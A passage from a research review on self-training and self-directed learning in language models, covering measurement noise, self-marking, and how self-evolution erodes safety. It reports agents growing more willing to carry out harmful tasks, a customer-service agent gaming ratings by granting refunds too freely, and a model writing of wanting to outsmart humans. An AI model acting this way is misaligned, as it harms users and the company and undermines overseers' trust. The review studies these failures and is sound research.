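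STaR gained 5.6 points but lost 106 problems that the model had previously solved more often than not. In both methods, the success rate on more than half of the lost problems fell by more than 23 points, the largest change in the frozen control. The counts would be lower on an ordinary test, because the model's results on these problems were unusually easy to shift in either direction.

The results of majority-vote training also varied widely by chance from run to run. On 175 of the problems, three runs with the same settings changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, while STaR gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points each time. A researcher who ran majority-vote training only once could easily have concluded that it works, or that it does harm.

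A change in writing style can also look like a loss of ability. After distillation, the model seemed to lose the ability to solve 177 of the 1,163 problems, more than after either form of self-training. But it had picked up its teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers that hit the length limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3% after one round. Among the answers it finished, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 84.5%. For this reason, Xu and colleagues left distillation's losses out of their conclusions.

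### How an untrained model "expands"

When a model newly solves a problem, it may have become more reliable at one it already solved occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Or it may have learned to solve one that was previously beyond its ability, which they call expansion.

Researchers commonly test for expansion by counting the problems that the original model failed on every attempt but the trained model solved at least once. Xu and colleagues applied this method to the frozen control, using 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, a difficult American school competition. In the first test, the model failed 25 problems on all 128 attempts. In the second, the same untrained model solved 7 of those 25, an expansion rate of 28%.

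It had solved each of the seven exactly once. As with SOAR's hard problems, a model can fail 128 times in a row and still have a small chance of success on each attempt. If that chance is one in 400, the model has a 27% chance of at least one success in its next 128 attempts. A handful of such problems is enough to produce several false expansions.

Requiring two correct attempts removes all seven, but it doesn't eliminate false gains. Xu and colleagues had 11 separate tests of the untrained model, largely because each training run began with one. They treated each test in turn as "before" and each of the others as "after", which gave them 110 comparisons with no training in between. Under the two-attempt rule, the untrained model still appeared to expand into 5.8% of its unsolved problems on average, and 13.6% in the worst case. A version of majority-vote training that practised on the AIME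 problems themselves scored 4.8%, less than the average for no training. Requiring five correct attempts reduced the false rate to 0.3%, but it would also miss small real improvements.

Few studies have 11 tests of the untrained model. With only four tests, the estimated false-positive rate under the two-success rule could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the researchers happened to have.

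### One baseline and a test for each problem

Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a statistical test. They combined all 11 tests of the untrained model into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. Then, for each problem, they calculated how likely the trained model's result would be if training had made no difference.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem in 1,408 attempts and the trained model solved it twice in 128. That is two successes in 1,536 attempts. If training had no effect, the successes could have fallen anywhere, and the chance that both fell among the trained model's attempts is:

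(128 / 1,536) × (127 / 1,535) ≈ 0.7%

With a single success, the chance of getting the result by luck would be 8.3% under Fisher's exact test, which is too high to rule out luck. Because a few of the 60 problems would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck, Xu and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. A problem then counted as improved only if the chance was below about 1%.

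As a check, they treated each of the 11 tests of the untrained model, in turn, as though it came from a trained model. The method found no improvements in any of them.

### Outside solutions against the model's own

The untrained model solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts, and it never solved ten of those 22. The table shows the number of problems on which the model improved after training on one shared set of practice problems.

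| Training | Change in accuracy, points | Never solved before (10) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, three runs | +13.0 to +15.8 | 2–4 | 6–7 | 25–26 |
| Majority vote, three runs | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 3–17 |
| STaR, one run | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Frozen control | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each run of distillation improved between 8 and 11 of the 22 rarely solved problems, while each run of self-training improved between 0 and 2. Distillation helped with everything, so its larger overall effect might explain the difference. But a regression that accounted for this still found that distillation made the odds of solving a rare problem nearly seven times what its overall gain over STaR would predict.

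The evidence on true expansion is inconclusive because only the ten problems that the model had never solved are relevant to it. Distillation improved five of them in at least one run and self-training improved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). With so few problems, even seven against two would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Xu and colleagues also state that no self-trained model solved any of these ten more than once in 128 attempts. That conflicts with the two improvements they count, since an improvement requires at least two successes.

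The training was short, with about 270 updates to a small set of added weights, and covered only one model. The practice problems were also much easier than AIME problems. The model could already solve most of them, so imitating its own solutions was unlikely to teach it much about the hardest AIME problems.

Xu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with agreement with the majority answer as the reward. All three runs on this set of practice problems ended with the model repeating itself endlessly, after one, two or three rounds. In one run, the training statistics showed no sign of the problem. Between the first and second rounds, the accuracy of the majority answers rose from 77.9% to 85.1% and the model agreed with itself more often, but the share of its test answers that ran into the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. A system that used its own agreement to decide when to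 stop would have kept training.

### How far a model's own marking can take it

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* measures what a model loses by grading its own answers. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver works out which. If Ann says "Bob and I are both liars", she must be lying, because a truthful person couldn't say it, so Bob must be truthful.

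The model makes eight attempts at each puzzle and judges each attempt 16 times. An attempt counts as good if at least 60% of the verdicts approve it and as bad if at least 60% reject it. The system discards the rest, then trains the model to prefer the good attempts to the bad ones. In oracle supervision, the correct answers replace the model's verdicts. The table shows Gemma 3 4B's accuracy, in percent, on puzzles with two to eight people.

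| Training | Model's own verdicts | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| One round on easy puzzles | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Three rounds on easy puzzles | 44.1 | – |
| Easy puzzles, then harder ones | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Self-marking produced an improvement of 13.8 points at best, compared with 22.3 points from true answers. Self-marking was a problem mainly on the harder puzzles. The model also reached 53.3% when it marked its own work on the easy puzzles and had true answers only for the harder ones, but it reached at most 48.0% when the two were swapped.

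At first, the model was only slightly better than chance at judging attempts. Given 50 correct attempts and 50 wrong ones, it accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Training had made the model better at judging attempts as well as at solving problems, which helps explain why later rounds still produced some improvement.

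A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma came much closer to matching oracle supervision. It criticised its own wrong attempts, revised them, and trained on the differences, which raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 52.8%. One round of training with true answers raised it to 53.6%. The comparison slightly favours self-marking, because the oracle version learned only from labelled attempts, without revisions. True answers also raised this model's accuracy by only 6.1 points, so self-marking had a small gap to close. In a 1-billion-parameter version, self-marking barely raised accuracy, from 7.8% to 8.4%, while true answers raised it to 12.5%. Larger models seem to mark their own work better, at least on these puzzles.

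The 4-billion-parameter model improved much less on ordinary mathematics problems, where many of the practice questions had no answer a program could check. Its score on MATH500 rose from 75.8% to 77.4%.

### Does training create ability or sharpen it?

After the 4-billion-parameter model marked its own answers to the logic puzzles for three rounds, its pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but its pass@32 barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. This improvement was sharpening, because the model got better at finding answers it could already reach within 32 attempts.

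Some studies find that training even reduces the share of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to work out short programs from examples of what they do to text. In all four training runs, the trained model solved more problems than the original with eight attempts per problem, but fewer with 64.

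A high pass@1 can also reflect something simpler than better reasoning. Reasoning models work under a limit on how many tokens they may write, and an unfinished answer scores zero. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the versions they had started from, before reinforcement learning. Yang divided each change in score into three parts:

change in score = finishing + reliability + reach

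Finishing means completing more answers within the limit, and reliability means getting more of the completed answers right. Reach covers problems that the original model completed eight times and got wrong every time. Luck alone would produce some of these, so Yang subtracted the score on problems with the two models' roles reversed, which serves much the same purpose as a frozen control.

Under tight limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. Where the original model had enough room, most of the gain was reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also used more attempts or a reading of the solutions to check 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. These checks confirmed only 3.5% of the apparent gains in reach.

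Both Strozzi and Xu et al. cite ProRL, a much longer course of reinforcement learning, as the main counterevidence. Strozzi reports that the ProRL model solved problems its starting model failed at every number of attempts tested. Yang's 20 models include a later version, ProRL v2, whose whole gain on physics came from finishing more answers when tested under the token limit used in its training. This suggests that claims that training expanded what a model can solve should include a check on answer length, though it doesn't refute the original ProRL result, which concerned other tasks.

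The model's starting point seems to matter a lot. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), a trillion-parameter model's pass@1024 rose early in reinforcement learning and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when the model had been trained only on general text. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@32. Both results are consistent with training first bringing out abilities that the model has never used in this way, then making them more reliable. All the models in Yang's study could already reason at length before reinforcement learning began, so there may have been little left to bring out.

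### Expansion with a teacher's help

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports a large increase in pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The method gives a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those at the edge of its ability. A teacher model then writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the learner trains on these solutions before reinforcement learning. Across five models that went through this cycle three times, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

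Before training, there were 538 cases in which one of the five models failed a test problem on all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved the problem at least once in 226 of these cases. The total number of such failures fell only to 350, so there must have been 38 new cases in which a model no longer solved a problem it could solve before.

The study reports no frozen control, and "at least once in 256 attempts" is the same kind of rule that produced seven false expansions in an untrained model. But by luck alone, a frozen model would on average gain about as many problems as it lost, so 226 gains against 38 losses is far too lopsided to be noise.

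The untrained models' low scores are a bigger concern. In this study, Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of MATH500 on its first attempt. Xu and colleagues tested a model of the same name on a 200-problem sample of MATH500 and measured about 83%. The gap may come from a shorter token limit, a different answer format or a different version of the model. If the limit or the format was responsible, the untrained models could have solved some of the 226 problems in a better test.

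Even if the expansion is real, the models had outside help. A few worked solutions gave them successful reasoning for problems on which all their own attempts had failed. This agrees with *Phantom Gains*, where a stronger model's solutions helped on problems the model rarely solved, while its own solutions mostly didn't. The curriculum study didn't test the same choice of problems without a teacher, so its gain can't be attributed to that choice.

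### Self-written tasks with a reliable checker

These audits provide little evidence about models that write their own problems, because the models in *Phantom Gains* and the logic-puzzle study both practised on problems that people had supplied. Xu and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to methods in which a model generates its own curriculum, which are designed to get beyond problems the model can already solve. The logic-puzzle study also treats Absolute Zero as a separate case, because that method relies on an outside checker.

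A reliable checker removes the errors that limited self-marking, and a proposer can in principle write the intermediate problems that a fixed list lacks, but neither guarantees expansion. Strozzi had an exact checker and an unlimited supply of new tasks, and still found only sharpening. But a random generator wrote those tasks without regard to what the model needed to practise, and the training lasted only a few rounds.

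For Absolute Zero, the closest evidence is Chae and colleagues' comparison, in which the trained models did worse at large k, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. SOAR retested its original model on the problems that model had failed, which works as a frozen control, but nothing checked the answers to its practice questions. Self-Guided Self-Play has the most reliable checker of these systems, but it counts a theorem as solved after a single success at any point in millions of attempts. An untrained prover would also solve more theorems with that many attempts, so a frozen control would need the same number.

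## What self-chosen training does to safety behaviour

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken that habit, just as it can make a model worse at problems it used to solve. Absolute Zero rewards a model for writing and solving coding puzzles but never for refusing a request. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models and agents that improve themselves in this and other ways become less safe.

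### Before and after self-training

Shao and colleagues compared four models released by Absolute Zero's developers with the models they were trained from, using the same harmful requests. HarmBench has 400 requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench about 21,300. For these three, the table gives the percentage of answers that a judging model counted as safe. For RedCode-Gen, which asks for 160 pieces of malicious code, the table gives the percentage of requests the model refused.

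| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| 7B coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 safety scores fell. HarmBench has 400 requests, so chance could account for a change of up to about 7 points, and the smaller drops there are weak evidence by themselves. On SALAD-Bench, chance could account for a change of less than 1 point. The 7B coder refused about 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code before training and only one afterwards.

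However, these were base models, so they had little safety training to lose. HEx-PHI also counts an answer as unsafe only if it fully carries out the request, so a model that gets better at following instructions can score as less safe even if it refuses just as often.

Shao and colleagues also tested agents that had trained on generated tasks. AgentGen, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks in machine-written environments, became less safe on 2,000 test cases. SEAgent learns to operate a computer from tasks that a curriculum generator makes harder as the agent improves. In 140 risky situations, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. With phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though each kind of situation had only about 14 tests.

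Ability matters here too, because SEAgent's success on ordinary word-processing tasks rose from 4.4% to 31.8% after training. But it also became more willing to carry out harmful tasks. Before training, it refused to edit a frightening message into a video meant to scare people and cause chaos, but afterwards it made the edit.

### Does the decline build up?

To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero again on two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate drifted downward in both runs. Each measurement was noisy, but the trend suggests that the loss came from many small updates rather than a single bad one.

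In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) repeated the experiment on small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama that did have safety training. They ran Absolute Zero and another self-training method, EVOL-RL, for 500 steps. The models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% by the end. The drop is far too large to be noise, and it appeared in all three models under both methods.

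Refusals fell mostly in the first 200 steps, then levelled off. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to do more damage, but their curves only weakly support this.

### Memory, tools and workflows

Agents can become less safe without any change to their weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent save lessons from three rounds of software repair, and its refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A simulated customer service agent gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and soon began giving refunds too freely. When agents built tools and reused them later, 65.5% of the tests ended unsafely on average, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of outside projects with hidden malicious code. The tool tests had no baseline measurement, so they show that the agents were careless but not whether they had become less safe. A program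 that optimised an agent's workflow for coding scores cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and picked one, sometimes the most detailed, which could also be the most harmful.

### The "uh-oh moment"

The most quoted warning sign from Absolute Zero is a passage that its Llama-3.1-8B model wrote at step 132. While planning a puzzle, the model set out to write a "ludicrous and convoluted" function, with the stated aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this the "uh-oh moment". They report seeing "several instances" of such passages, which appeared "occasionally", but give no count.

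The passage sounds less sinister when read alongside the instructions. The proposer's prompt tells the model that a "test subject" will have to work out the answer, and calls the exercise an IQ test. The model had therefore already been told to stump someone when it wrote that it wanted to stump everyone. The puzzle it then had to produce could do no harm.

A training run also generates a huge amount of text, and researchers notice the strangest parts. To find out whether self-play had changed anything, they would need to give the same prompt many times to the Llama model from before self-play and count how often it wrote something similar. The passage is a good reason to run that test, but it is very weak evidence that the model's aims changed.

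### How many requests does a safety test need?

A small safety test can easily give the wrong result. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu and colleagues put ten harmful requests to a model at several points during STaR training and saw refusals fall by ten points, but the drop disappeared when they used 50 requests.

They then ran the 50-request test three times on the same saved models, taking four answers to each request. For majority-vote training, the measured changes in refusals were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, but neither of the other runs supported it.

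A rule of thumb gives the smallest drop that a test can reliably detect:

smallest reliable drop ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The factor of 2.8 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real drop at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 requests, the standard error of the change was about 4 points, so the smallest reliable drop was about 11 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, which gives:

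requests needed ≈ 50 × (11 / drop in points)²

Detecting a 10-point drop takes about 60 requests, a 5-point drop about 240, and a 2-point drop about 1,500. With ten requests, a test can reliably detect only a drop of about 25 points. Collecting more answers to the same requests helps much less, because a model tends to respond to a given request the same way each time. The 200 answers in the larger test gave only about as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones.

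Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change in refusals was smaller than about 11 points. Nearly all the drops that Shao and colleagues found on HarmBench, HEx-PHI and SALAD-Bench are smaller than that, so the two studies don't conflict. The models in *Phantom Gains* didn't choose their practice problems, so the result can't show whether self-chosen practice is safe.

### Forgetting, chosen tasks or new aims

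The simplest explanation for the decline is ordinary forgetting, which can happen even if the training material is harmless. Shao and colleagues examined Absolute Zero's puzzles and found nothing harmful in them. They then fine-tuned the original 7B coder to imitate the correct solutions from a self-play run. Its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, whereas self-play lowered it only to 63.5%. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a related problem in reasoning models, which can generate justifications for answering a harmful request, and then answer it, after harmless training in mathematics or coding.

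The model's choice of tasks could still make the decline in safety worse. Rewarding a proposer for difficulty does not encourage it to include tasks that the model should refuse, while people writing a syllabus could add some. Shao and colleagues' comparison can't test this, because both versions learned from self-made puzzles.

Safety can also decline when people choose the tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories from harmless tasks that people had set. All seven models tested became less safe, with no change to their weights. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser requests without memories and 51% with them. With extra instructions of the same length instead of memories, the figure was 38%, so the content of the memories was responsible for the increase. The memories mostly described how to get things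 done, not when to stop. Some of the harm came from greater competence. In up to 39% of the household cases where a model turned unsafe, the memories mainly fixed the format of its output, which allowed it to complete a harmful task it had previously failed.

A change in aims would be more serious than either of these, because the model would be pursuing something new and not just complying more readily. Refusal tests can't detect such a change, because a model that does whatever its user asks will fail them even if it has no goal of its own. Harmful actions that nobody requested, in many different situations, would be better evidence. The refund agent comes closest to this, since it pursued high ratings at the company's expense. But it had learned from its saved records that refunds earned high ratings, and in a related test with hand-written records, the unsafe behaviour disappeared when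 the models had no memory.

Researchers could separate forgetting from the effect of chosen tasks by measuring how task choice affects refusals of harmful requests, rather than skill. They would give three copies of one safety-trained model the same kind and amount of training, one on tasks it chose, one on random tasks and one on human-written tasks, and compare them with a copy that got no further training. Forgetting would be enough to explain an equal drop in refusals across the three trained copies, but a larger drop in the copy that chose its own tasks would show that the choice mattered. Detecting a change in the model's aims would also require tests in which nobody asks for anything harmful.

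Shao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues each report parts of this experiment, but none reports comparing self-chosen tasks with other tasks. Refusals fell by about 25 points in Liu and colleagues' self-play runs and by less than 11 in *Phantom Gains*, but the models, training methods, amount of training and test requests all differed, so combining these results would not isolate the effect of self-chosen tasks. A first step that needs little compute would be to run SALAD-Bench on the models trained on human-written problems that Zhao and colleagues used as a comparison for Absolute Zero, some of which started from the same 7B model.

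### Remedies

Shao and colleagues tried to repair the 7B model after self-play by training it on 1,000 examples that paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Its safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below the original 64.0%. The gain was 13 requests out of 400 and could be chance. For the coding agent with memory, they added an instruction to treat past lessons as references, not rules. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, far short of the original 99.4%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals in an agent's memory made it safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

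Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss during training. They used 1,429 harmful prompts to find the internal features, or patterns of activity, that contribute most to refusals. These made up less than 2% of all the features they examined. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

new objective = usual objective − λ × drift in the safety features

The drift measures how far those features have moved from their original activity, and λ sets its weight. With this penalty, refusals stayed above 95% and the models' skills improved about as much as without it. Using a separate model to penalise unsafe answers protected refusals less well and slowed learning. In longer runs of up to 5,000 steps, the feature penalty still kept refusals above 95%.

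A heavy penalty also makes a model refuse harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report keeping these refusals below 18%, which would still annoy many users. They give λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, so the exact trade-off is unclear. The features they protect also don't account for all refusals, since the Llama model still refused 48.7% of harmful requests when they switched those features off completely.

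## How to test self-directed learning as a separate capability

Tests of refusals and dangerous skills describe a model only at the time of testing. A model that can work out what it needs to practise may later gain a skill that it lacked during the test, or one that its developer had withheld. The main argument for testing self-directed learning separately is that it would help developers judge how long their other test results will remain valid.

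### The hacking skills withheld from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its Kimi K3 model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that hacking ability rose steadily with the extra training. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the ordinary coding exercises.

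Moonshot measured the effect with tasks based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. The extra training therefore added 57.2 points with the security data and 47.7 without it, so removing the data prevented only about a sixth of the rise.

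Moonshot's comparison shows how large the gap was at release, but not how long it will last. The company said it would publish the weights by 4 November. After that, anyone could train the model further, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) points out that a developer has little control over an open model once it has spread. If the user let the model plan that training, the time it took to close the gap would depend partly on how well the model chose what to practise.

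Researchers have measured how much training it takes to restore withheld knowledge, but people selected the training material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that the effect of filtering a 6.9-billion-parameter model's training data lasted through fine-tuning on up to 305 million tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to lose the knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after the strictest filtering as after unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that actively suppressed medical knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. A model that had to find its own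 material could learn much more slowly than the models in these studies, or faster if it chose better material than the researchers did.

The Kimi case also shows why a test has to separate the effect of choosing what to practise from the effect of practice in general. Most of the rise in hacking ability remained after the security data was removed, presumably because ordinary coding practice also helps with hacking. A model could similarly regain a withheld skill through other practice, without choosing to practise that skill.

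### Do tests of AI research already cover the danger?

Developers already test whether models can do AI research, and an agent that trains models well has to find good practice material. A high score on a benchmark such as PostTrainBench would therefore be a warning even if nobody had measured the agent's choices separately. A critic could add that the danger depends on how much the model improves overall, since a model that becomes good at hacking through random exercises is just as dangerous as one that chose its exercises carefully.

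The critic is right about the total gain, so a useful test has to report it alongside the choice effect. But a model that chooses practice well can still score low on a research benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for instance, scored much lower on PostTrainBench in one command-line program than in another. If someone later gave such an agent better tools, its judgement about practice would start to matter, and its low score would not have predicted this. The agents in these benchmarks also train a weaker model instead of learning something new themselves, and an agent that learns by saving skill files doesn't need to know how to train a model.

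The critic has a better argument under CSIS's standard, which requires a dangerous capability to materially weaken a constraint on a credible path to harm. The constraint here is the need for an expert who knows what a model should practise. If random exercises work about as well, the need for an expert was never much of a constraint.

Published experiments give different results for how much the choosing matters. Training Absolute Zero's proposer added 1.4 points. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trained a model that writes optimisation problems as stories and learns to turn the stories back into equations and code. When the proposer wasn't trained, average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.1%. In *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), removing the learned proposer lowered performance by 10.6 points, more than removing any other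 part. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a range from 1.4 to 10.6 points is a good reason to measure the effect. It isn't yet a reason to treat self-directed learning as a danger separate from AI research, and the measurement could well become part of the existing research tests.

### Published controls

Some studies already vary only the choice of tasks. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) trains the same models on the same collection of mathematics problems and changes only how the system picks the next problem, with random picks as the baseline. In their experiments with a single target goal, Pappalardo and colleagues also made sure that no method could fail just because it never tried the target. One learner practised only the target, and every other learner spent at least 4 of every 64 goal selections on it.

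A model that writes its own tasks has no existing pool of tasks to sample at random. *The Chase Is the Curriculum* instead has a model write a pool in the first round and train on it without ever updating it. This control did better than the untrained model, so the self-written data helped even when the system didn't adapt it. The full method beat the control by more than 15 points on PhantomWiki, a test of multi-step reasoning. But on IFEval, a test of following instructions, no form of self-play beat the untrained Qwen model, so the benefit depends on what the test measures.

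*GEPA-Curator* (2026) compares a language model's choice of tasks with that of a simple numerical rule, which rests a task for one round after three successes in a row and for three rounds after three failures. The two did about equally well on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps. On tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, the language model chose much better because the automatic grader was unreliable. The rule can't distinguish a task with erratic grades from one that the agent has half learned, which is the noise trap again, with the noise in the grading instead of the task. A language model can read the record of the attempt and see that the grader was at fault.

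### A test built from these controls

The test described here is a construction. Its parts come from published experiments, but it isn't an existing benchmark.

The skill should be harmless and new to the model, so testers could invent a small programming language. Nobody will have written about it online, and a program can check the answers. Some commands should make sense only after the model has learned simpler ones, because otherwise the order of practice would hardly matter. The testers then generate a pool of 20,000 exercises, ranging from single commands to long programs, and include some that are impossible. They should report how many are impossible, because MAGELLAN's lead over random choice depended partly on how much of its pool was useless.

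The test then has four steps:

1. The model reads a manual for the language and a description of the pool.
2. It picks 500 exercises, trains on them by a method the testers have fixed, and sees which kinds it still fails. It does this ten times.
3. Other copies of the model train in the same way on the same number of exercises, but someone or something else picks them.
4. Every copy takes a hidden test of new programs.

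| Who picks the exercises | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The model itself | – |
| A random draw from the same pool | Whether choosing helped |
| A person who writes a syllabus from the same information | How close the model comes to an expert |
| Another model with the same information | Whether the model has a special advantage in planning its own practice |
| Nobody, because this copy gets no training (the frozen control) | How much of the change is noise |

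The other model should be about as good at the language as the learner. Otherwise, a difference between their choices could just reflect how well each understood the manual.

Choosing what to practice also uses compute. Testers could give every copy the same amount of practice, then repeat the random condition with extra practice that uses as much compute as the model used to choose. A similar correction removed most of CompassPlay's lead on mathematics.

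The two main results are:

total gain = score after self-chosen practice − score of the frozen control

choice effect = gain from self-chosen practice − gain from random practice

The choice effect equals the difference between the two trained copies' scores, because both gains use the same frozen control as their baseline. The table applies the formulas to two imaginary models, using invented numbers.

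| Practice | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen control) | 12% | 12% |
| Random exercises | 41% | 24% |
| Self-chosen exercises | 41% | 36% |
| Another model's choices | 42% | 33% |
| Human syllabus | 46% | 40% |
| **Total gain** | 29 points | 24 points |
| **Choice effect** | 0 points | 12 points |

Model A gains more, but its choices of exercises contribute nothing because it learns the language from almost any exercises. A reader who saw only its rise from 12% to 41% could easily conclude that it had directed its own learning. Half of Model B's gain comes from its choices. For Model B, the human expert's syllabus beats random exercises by 16 points, and the model's own choices achieve three quarters of that improvement. Its choices also beat the other model's by 3 points, which would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

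Both results matter for safety, but they suggest different precautions. Preventing Model A from choosing its exercises would not slow its learning, while doing the same to Model B would halve its gain.

### The foresight score

A model can choose well without predicting anything, for example by returning to whatever it has just failed. To measure prediction separately, testers could show the model several batches of exercises before training and ask how many points each would add to its score. They would then train a fresh copy on each batch and compare the measured gains with the predictions:

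foresight score = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of a constant guess)

The constant guess is the average measured gain, used as the forecast for every batch. A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the constant guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Here is an example with invented numbers, in points.

| Batch | Predicted gain | Measured gain | Model's squared error | Squared error of guessing 4 |
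|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Loops | 8 | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Text handling | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Long programs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 6 | 54 |

The foresight score is 1 − 6/54, or about 0.89. Another model that overestimated every gain by exactly 10 points would score about −6.4, even though it would rank the batches perfectly and choose the right one. Testers should therefore also report how well the predicted order matches the measured order. Because some practice helps only later, they could ask for a second forecast of the gain after a fixed follow-up session.

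The measured gains are noisy too, so even a perfect forecaster would usually score below 1. Training several copies on each batch and averaging the results would reduce the noise.

### How well models predict their own behaviour

The idea of scoring predictions against a simple guess comes from Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about the models' own behaviour. For example, models had to predict how likely they were to answer a problem correctly, or whether a change to the prompt would change their answer.

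In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple mathematics problem. When the researchers added a short misleading statement to the prompt, GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. When asked separately, both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would use certain built-in functions at 92%, but it used them in one of five attempts.

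Raw accuracy would make such predictions look better than they are. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng, Assis and Wang therefore subtract from the model's score the score of a simple predictor that uses only how often each result occurs. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average after this subtraction, at 0.147.

They compare this with a maximum of 1, but a model can't reach 1 on questions where the simple predictor does well. If that predictor scores 0.8, perfect self-prediction gets only 0.2. The foresight score divides by the constant guess's error to avoid this problem.

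Reinforcement learning on questions of this kind improved the average lead of all three trained models, which came from different developers, so a low foresight score might rise quickly with practice. But the gains don't seem to depend on privileged access to the model's own workings. After training, a Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model predicted its own, although a comparison between Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B showed an advantage for self-prediction. General ability appears to matter at least as much as self-knowledge, which is a good reason to include another model's choices in the test.

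None of the nine kinds of question is about how training would change the model. Predicting the effect of a month's practice is probably harder than predicting a response to an edited prompt. But a model may not need very accurate predictions to choose what to practice, since even a scrambled map of the goals sometimes helped in Pappalardo and colleagues' experiments.

### Handing over one decision at a time

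The main comparison covers only the choice of tasks. To test the rest of self-directed learning, testers could start with a version in which people make all five decisions, then hand the model one decision at a time.

| Decision | What the model decides | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
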